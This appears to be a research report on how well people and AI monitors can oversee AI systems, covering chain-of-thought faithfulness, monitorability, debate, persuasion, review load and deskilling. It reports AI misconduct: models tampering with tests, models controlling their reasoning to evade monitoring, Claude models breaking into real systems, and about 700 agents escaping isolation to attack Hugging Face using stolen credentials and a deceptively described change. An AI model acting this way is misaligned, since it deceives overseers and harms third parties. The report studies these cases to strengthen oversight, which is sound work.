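In some tasks, people can confirm an answer quickly once they know where to look. A law student who sees the date of the last payment highlighted on page 31 can check it in seconds. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that suggested answers to questions about long stories sent people back to passages they had missed. On tedious logic puzzles and questions about humour, people tended to accept wrong suggestions instead of thinking for themselves, because checking a suggestion took as much effort as solving the problem. This difference in how easily answers can be checked also helps to explain why the court assistant did little harm even though it gave verdicts, while verdicts misled DeepMind's fact-checkers. Court filings usually contain everything needed to decide whether a legal requirement is met, whereas a few quotations from the web may leave out the one that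 matters.

Results also depend on whether people and the AI make different mistakes. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed an assistant coaxing a user into revealing a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini detected suspicious links. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). People can therefore be a more useful check on an AI model than a second model is, even when they are less accurate than the second model. Showing people the answers of the model they are checking reduces this advantage, because their mistakes become more like that model's.

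One remedy, which Shi and colleagues suggest testing, would be to have people record a judgement before they see any advice. This preserves an independent opinion but gives up most of the time that an assistant saves, and an overseer with 72 seconds for each action may not have long enough to do this.

Finally, researchers use "the AI was wrong" in two senses. In the question-answering studies, the same model supplies both the answer under review and the help. In code review, the critic plainly helps when it finds a mistake by the code's author. The hard case is a mistake that the critic also misses. CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer do well in the first case, but there is little evidence on how they do in the second.

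### A trial of the hard case

Researchers could test this directly by having programmers review real changes written by a coding agent. They would randomly assign the programmers to work alone, with an AI critic's evidence, or with its evidence and verdict, and give every group the same amount of time. They would then score the programmers separately on the bugs the critic found, the bugs it missed and the correct code it challenged. The critic would pass if programmers using it found more bugs in total than those working alone, and no fewer of the bugs it missed.

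The size of the trial would depend on how often the critic misses a bug. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 45 per cent in the share of these missed bugs that people catch, each group would need to make about 375 independent judgements on code changes that contain one. By comparison, Xu and colleagues had 76 questions on which the AI was wrong. If the critic misses a bug in 5 per cent of changes, each group would have to review about 7,500 changes. Planting extra bugs would reduce the number of reviews needed, but people will look harder than they do at work if a third of the changes contain a bug, and McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally.

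Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could supply enough cases and would also show whether reviewers' habits change with long use of the assistant. This test would require the court to keep sending some cases to reviewers who cannot see the assistant's recommendations. Otherwise, nobody could tell which of the assistant's mistakes a person working alone would have caught.

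## Can people rely on the reasoning that AI systems show them?

A programmer reviewing a coding agent's work relies heavily on what the agent wrote: the code, the explanation and, if the agent's developer makes it available, the chain of thought. An AI critic that helps her reads the same text. The chain of thought may leave out what produced the answer, and an argument can mislead even when every statement in it is true. The critic may also miss a mistake for the same reason the agent made it.

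### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a large model's internal computations well enough to compare them with its written reasoning. To test how faithful the reasoning is, researchers change something that may affect the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the standard test:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and chooses, say, B.
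2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random, say D, and ask again with an added line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model now chooses D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

Suppose a model switches to the suggested answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the professor's suggestion in 60 of those cases, which gives it a score of 30 per cent. In the other 140 cases, an overseer would see what looks like an independent argument for that answer. Outside the laboratory, the influence might be the user's opinion or a leaked answer key.

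The score is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it would have switched to D on some questions without any hint. If that accounts for 40 of the 200 switches, there was no influence to disclose in those cases. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so finding the word "professor" in its reasoning doesn't show that the hint affected the answer. Even when the hint did have an effect, leaving it out may not be unfaithful. The professor's opinion might lead the model to look harder at D, find a good argument for it and choose D because of that argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues from experiments on small models that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but an overseer still wants to know what drew the model towards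 D.

The hint test also detects only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes three, each of which needs its own test.

| What may be wrong | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on its answer first and wrote the reasons afterwards | Plant a hint | The answer changes but the reasoning does not mention the hint |
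| The model needs to write at length, but the words do not describe its computation | Remove or alter written steps | The answer does not change as it should |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model does worse |

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that researchers ran tests like the last two on Claude models some years ago, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The results can be ambiguous. If someone changes a 35 to a 36 partway through a calculation and the final answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its written working, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Lie to Me* also describes a study in which three models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions.

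### When written reasoning is most informative

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that overseers can manage without complete faithfulness, because what matters in practice is whether a monitor can tell what the model is doing. They point out that perfectly faithful reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. An incomplete account may still contain the sentence that reveals a plan to cheat.

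They used three kinds of test. The first is a version of the hint test in which the monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the answer. The second uses problems with only a few routes to the right answer, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took. The third uses tasks whose outcome shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but every test passes, the model must have interfered with the tests, and the monitor has to detect this from the reasoning.

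A monitor could score well on hints by always blaming the hint. To prevent this, Guan and colleagues also gave it reasoning from runs without a hint and told it, falsely, that there had been one. Outside the hint tests, which need a slightly different formula, they scored each monitor by

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of real cases and clears 95 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.86. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

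Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can often match the performance of a larger model that thinks briefly by having a smaller one think for longer. The smaller model is then easier to monitor but uses more computing power. In preliminary tests, asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

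Written reasoning is likely to be most informative on hard tasks, where the model has to write down intermediate results to succeed. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored highly on difficult problems. The ratings describe ordinary behaviour, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

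On an easy task, a model may settle on its answer before it writes anything. An overseer can therefore rely more on ten pages of working for a difficult proof than on two lines explaining why a file is safe to delete. Agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion takes no calculation, so a model's decision to agree may not appear in its written reasoning.

Overseers need the reasoning most when everything else looks normal. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In the earlier example of deleted tests, a monitor can at least see from the action log that three files are missing. If an agent's actions look normal and its reasoning doesn't mention the problem, the monitor has no evidence of it.

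### Measurements on current models

Models can do a growing range of tasks without written working, and GPT-6 Astra's success at mathematics is the clearest example. This matters because Korbak and colleagues' case for protecting readable reasoning rests partly on models needing to write. Companies have also reported changes in how easy their models are to monitor and in how well the models can control what appears in their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures* collects these results.

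| Model | Ease of monitoring | Control over its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially lower than for previous models | Substantially greater than GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Lower than for past models, though the reasoning is still legible and informative | No greater than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, allowing for length |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models | Slightly greater than Mythos Preview's, with the most effective prompt |

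The companies use different tests, so readers can't use the table to rank the three models. Anthropic's automated audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models do better on that measure.

AISI has tested whether models can control their reasoning by explicitly telling them to leave particular content out of it. 凤凰网 reports that recent models do this better than earlier ones but still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, and a model that can control its reasoning may not use that ability to hide anything. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected.

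OpenAI has also become less hopeful. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the models they tested, and they saw no particular reason to worry about the trends. OpenAI's more pessimistic forecast in November 2026 relied on two indirect measures, control and the ability to reason without writing, but Astra's own results also support it. A written plan to cheat is still good evidence that a model is cheating. Finding no such plan was never proof that a model isn't cheating, and it is becoming weaker evidence.

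### Winning through a judge's biases

In a debate or a consultation, the judge reads an argument that an AI system wrote for her. A debater trained to win learns whatever persuades its judge, which may not be the truth. For example, if a judge tends to choose the case with more figures when two seem equally strong, training rewards a debater for adding figures, even irrelevant ones. Kenton and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when their critic learned to win by writing more.

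If judges favour longer arguments or ones with figures, both debaters can use that bias equally well, so its effects may partly cancel out. This doesn't happen when judges favour a particular conclusion. If the officials choosing a transport network badly want the tunnel to be affordable, the debater who says it is has an advantage, and the other needs better evidence to be equally convincing. With a single adviser, nobody has the job of pointing out either kind of bias.

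A debater can also mislead with true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater could prove it with many different pieces of evidence, but it chooses the ones that hint at neglected maintenance. Because the debater says only true things, the opponent has no false statement to attack. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe but may also blame the maintenance crew, although nobody argued for that conclusion or tested it.

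Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of debate in which one debater states a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any wrong ones. Both estimate the probabilities from samples, so the rules have to allow small errors. A debater that errs slightly in the same direction every time can stay within that allowance and still win, while the transcript reveals more and more about the unstated matter.

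The paper's partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average of many recent statements as well as single ones. Honest errors tend to cancel out in an average, which makes a consistent lean easier to detect. Checking the average over 100 rounds can expose a lean ten times smaller than checking one round can, but it gives the judge more work. The analysis involves no human judges and measures only how much information the transcript carries, not whether anyone forms a false belief. The remedy also doesn't address how a debater chooses which evidence to mention. In the bridge case, the council could hold a separate debate about who was at fault before acting on any impression of blame.

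### How persuasive AI is with real people

People are easy to influence in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinion further than every group of human persuaders in the study.

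| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI's advantage seems to come from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

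An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to sense which claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a serious problem for a judge who relies on her impression of an argument. Checking every claim from a 14-minute conversation, at ten minutes each, would take her more than six hours.

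In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. But this fading is little help to an overseer who has to decide within the hour whether to approve an action.

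In one experiment, covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use changed opinions far less than open persuasion did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a simple vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

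The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. But low exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60 per cent, their opinions moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations. The chatbot had instructions to mention the policy only in passing, which probably weakened its case. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and part of that shift remained three weeks later.

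An overseer who asks an AI adviser whether a plan is safe has raised the subject herself and will read the answer closely. This makes the exchange more like a paid conversation than everyday use, so the small covert effect should not reassure her much. She does have protections that the participants lacked, such as a duty to check, access to the evidence and perhaps a second system arguing the other side, but neither experiment shows how much these help.

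### Mistakes that checkers share

A second AI system could do the checking that people have no time for. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and developers often build them from their own models. Models trained on similar data can share mistakes, and if the same raters rewarded them, they may also share a bias towards answers that only look good.

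Shi and colleagues measured correlations between errors, which give a sense of how much this matters. If an agent and its checker each get 10 per cent of cases wrong, the share of the agent's errors that the checker also gets wrong is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the 10 per cent error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Share of the agent's errors that the checker also makes |
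|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% |
| 0.41 (as between people and a model) | 47% |
| 0.60 (as between Sonnet and Gemini) | 64% |
| 1 (identical) | 100% |

Sonnet and Gemini share errors even though they come from different companies, so buying a monitor from another supplier doesn't make it independent. Two models from one company may share even more errors. But the correlations come from answering questions, and detecting misconduct is a different task. A model that can't solve a problem might still detect that another model has tampered with the tests.

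A monitor can also adopt a mistake from the text it reads. *Transparency Disclosures* warns that rationalisations in an agent's reasoning may mislead a monitor even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. In four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A monitor that believed the same instructions could mistake the break-ins for part of the exercise. Checking the record for public internet addresses would not depend on that belief.

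Anthropic later used such a check. Its first search, an AI-run scan of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company discovered the omission while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because the first search never covered the transcripts with the fourth incident, its failure is not evidence that Claude overlooks its own faults. But if Claude does overlook them, the second search would have the same weakness, because Claude did the final review.

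Adding different kinds of checker helps most when they fail for different reasons. A person, another company's model and a simple program that reads network logs can each catch something the others miss. The added checker need not be the strongest available. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor usually did better with more time to think, and gained more from that time when it could read the chain of thought. More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each of three checkers wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent actions and any one of them can stop the work, together they could stop up to 6 per cent of innocent actions.

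### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can also judge a developer's whole case for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in those tests less informative.

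In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

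People can conclude less from a clean result if they doubt that the tests would detect a fault. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would reveal such a fault nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If they would reveal it only three times out of ten, a pass lowers it to about 7 per cent. Confidence based on models' limited capability also weakens as models improve.

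The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Evaluators working inside a company could test the monitoring directly. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that they check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use of AI agents and would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. The evaluators could stage a few hundred known faults in closed test environments and give the same records to the company's monitor, another developer's monitor and human reviewers, with and without the chain of thought. The number of faults that all of them missed would show how much protection the extra checkers add.

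## Do people keep the time and skill that checking takes?

Most experiments on oversight last a few hours and give people a set time for each question. Programmers who supervise coding agents do it every working day, and the agents produce more and more code. Some researchers therefore expect people to run out of time, attention or practice long before AI systems become too clever for them to check. A faulty change that any competent engineer would recognise still gets through if nobody reads it properly.

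### Designing agents for the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and use agents makes oversight worse. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a plan with many steps and foreseeing what could go wrong. The agent produces logs faster than she can read them, and its repeated requests for permission wear her down until she approves without looking.

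Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight needs. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare failure that requires a person to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a tired person's quick approval as a sign of success, their models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that lead to more quick approvals.

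Their answer is to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. They propose measures of six kinds:

| Kind of measure | What developers or employers would do |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Have the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's; let her choose when to see AI output; ask what evidence would change her mind; require explicit verification before a risky step |
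| Fewer decisions | Define what an agent may do without approval; group related actions into one review; leave mechanical checks to software |
| Monitoring | Track whether reviews get shorter, disagreements rarer or requests for evidence less common; plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them; compare agents' summaries with their action logs |
| Training | Have people regularly do the work without AI; teach them which errors to expect and how to notice their own fading attention |
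| Workload | Enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long jobs across shifts |
| Roles | Choose overseers who have the expertise and gain nothing from approving; drop output targets that punish careful checking |

Some of these measures, such as recording a view first, take time that overseers lack, but others save it. If a company's rules let its agents make 1,900 of their 2,000 weekly changes without approval, the engineer who had 72 seconds for each change has 24 minutes for each of the other 100. But she will never see a dangerous change that the rules class as routine.

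Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may start changing how they work to score well. Users may also dislike systems that slow them down, even when those systems reduce over-reliance.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of the evidence they cite for lasting damage consists of self-reports or studies that did not test oversight, such as one that measured brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues also did not test their own measures.

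### A company that doubled its output

The evidence on time is stronger. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of code changes accepted per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

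The number of changes proposed by each active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. They can't be more precise because developers chose when to start using the tools and output also rose among those who did not use them. More people were also writing code, so the company's total volume of changes grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

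| Share of proposed changes | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by a machine | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes grew so much. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 over the same length of time by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

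Waiting times also got worse where people reviewed carefully. Among accepted changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth originally took more than about 63 hours from first edit to acceptance. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all accepted changes together, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell as more changes skipped the slow queue. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster.

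Changes written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time was mostly waiting.

The obvious measures of quality hardly changed. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem) rose 1.4 times per developer while changes in general rose 1.8 times, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

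The company may have lost nothing. Much of the human review may have caught little that a machine would miss, and the machine reviewers, of the kind OpenAI built for its coding agent, may have been good enough to replace it. But reverts count only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo, so with fewer people reading the code, faults may stay in it for longer. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, though He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or new. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. However, the results don't show that the machines check as well as people did, and such measures would not detect slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

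The company could find out by picking 400 changes at random from those that no person had reviewed and having people review each one thoroughly. If they found no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults would very likely be below 0.75 per cent, because a higher rate would leave less than a 5 per cent chance of 400 clean results. That assumes the reviewers recognise every serious fault, so the company should plant a few known ones among the 400 as a check.

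This evidence comes from one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet. In public projects, human review of agents' work may have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that on the code-sharing site GitHub, the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. But often the only reviewer was the person who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author.

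### What reviewers say about the load

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others. About 240 to 320 people answered each question about how review had changed since AI began writing code.

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
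|---|---|---|
| Review is more mentally draining | 56 | 24 |
| I have less patience and focus for it | 53 | 19 |
| I more often review less thoroughly than I want to | 47 | 19 |
| Authors more often cannot explain their changes | 49 | 26 |
| Review feels less like mentoring | 62 | 19 |

Some interviewees blamed pressure from colleagues and managers. One said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others complained that authors had not read the code their agents produced, so the reviewer was the first person to think about it. Reviewers had once checked trusted colleagues' work less closely, but now they often couldn't tell how much of it the colleague had written.

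The survey offers little evidence that AI reviewers solve the problem. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. Nearly half worried, at least half the time, that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. Over-reliance was the only major problem for which developers offered no helpful remedy.

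Respondents preferred to stop poor work from reaching the reviewer. The most popular measure was to have authors check their own changes, by hand or with an AI tool, before asking for a review. Respondents also wanted authors to explain what a change was for. Both measures would shift some of the reviewer's work back to the author.

These are opinions from a survey that fewer than one in ten of the people invited answered, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to take part. Still, the complaints fit what He and colleagues measured at another company, where silent approvals multiplied. But 71 per cent of respondents also said they now concentrate more on higher-level matters such as a change's design and purpose. That could be a good use of reviewers' limited attention if machines reliably handle the small faults.

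### Lost skill and lost attention

A tired reviewer who approves a bad change may still have the skill to reject it tomorrow. Researchers can observe this kind of over-reliance while people are using an assistant. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the assistant and compare the results with what they could do before they used it.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the lining of the bowel on live video. AI tools draw a box around possible growths. In 2025 Budzyn and colleagues compared experienced doctors' unassisted examinations from before and after AI became routine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change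 in which patients the doctors examined without AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

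| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed detectably from its starting level. This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

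The two studies may not conflict. Budzyn and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, citing an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less when the tool was on. Doctors who are used to waiting for the tool to draw a box may search less carefully even when it is off, then recover the habit of searching after they stop using the tool altogether. Such a lapse in attention would last for weeks instead of minutes, and regular unaided work might cure it.

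A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unassisted detection held steady for three years after they began using AI. Doctors improve with experience, though, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

It is hard to know how far any of this applies to people who oversee agents. Finding a growth on a screen is a narrow visual skill, whereas judging a change to a large program also requires knowledge of the program, which keeps changing. Someone who stops reading the code will fall behind even if her general ability is intact. Newman and colleagues' survey is also little help in judging whether newcomers ever acquire the skills their older colleagues have, because only 8 per cent of its respondents had started reviewing after AI began writing code.

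A trial could separate these effects. Researchers would randomly assign programmers to work with or without AI for six months, then test everyone without it, immediately and again after a month of unaided work. If the AI group did worse at first but recovered within the month, they would probably have lost a habit of attention. If they were still behind, they would need retraining, and a company would be unwise to rely on them to take over when its AI tools failed.

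### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people tried to find out what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

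The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had been only one million, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than thirty years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these often divided the work among further agents. This used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents picked out passages for the investigators to inspect and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

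The investigators found several mistakes in the agents' work, some only after a long delay. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

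About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had themselves been running GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They expect that other errors remain. They think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that they could not have done an investigation like this in the time they had without AI.

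The investigators' conclusions were more reliable where they could draw a small random sample. To check how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. But a random sample would probably have missed the most serious thing an agent did, and to find that, the investigators had to rely on what other agents chose to show them.

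### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse that output.

These duties do not yet apply. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the rules that lawmakers agreed to postpone. The start date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date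 of August 2028.

The law's list of abilities is sensible, but an overseer with the power to intervene may not have time to use it. Reviewers at the company that doubled its output could reject any change they looked at, yet they approved more and more changes without comment. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules give little indication of whether an overseer can realistically do what is required at each decision.

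Warning people about over-reliance may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. A regulator would learn more from results than from training certificates. It could ask what share of planted faults overseers catch at the end of a normal shift, how long they spend on each decision, and how well they do the same work without AI.

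Ordinary software development is not on the list of high-risk uses. The company that He and colleagues studied could therefore keep approving changes automatically after December 2027, and Article 14 would not require anyone to read them.

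## Is a verified result enough when nobody understands it?

Mathematics is the clearest place to see what happens when people rely on reasoning that none of them has followed, because a proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published computer code but no paper. The next day, the communities that maintain the proof checker Lean and its library declared the proof correct.

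### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for any number s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part ½. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

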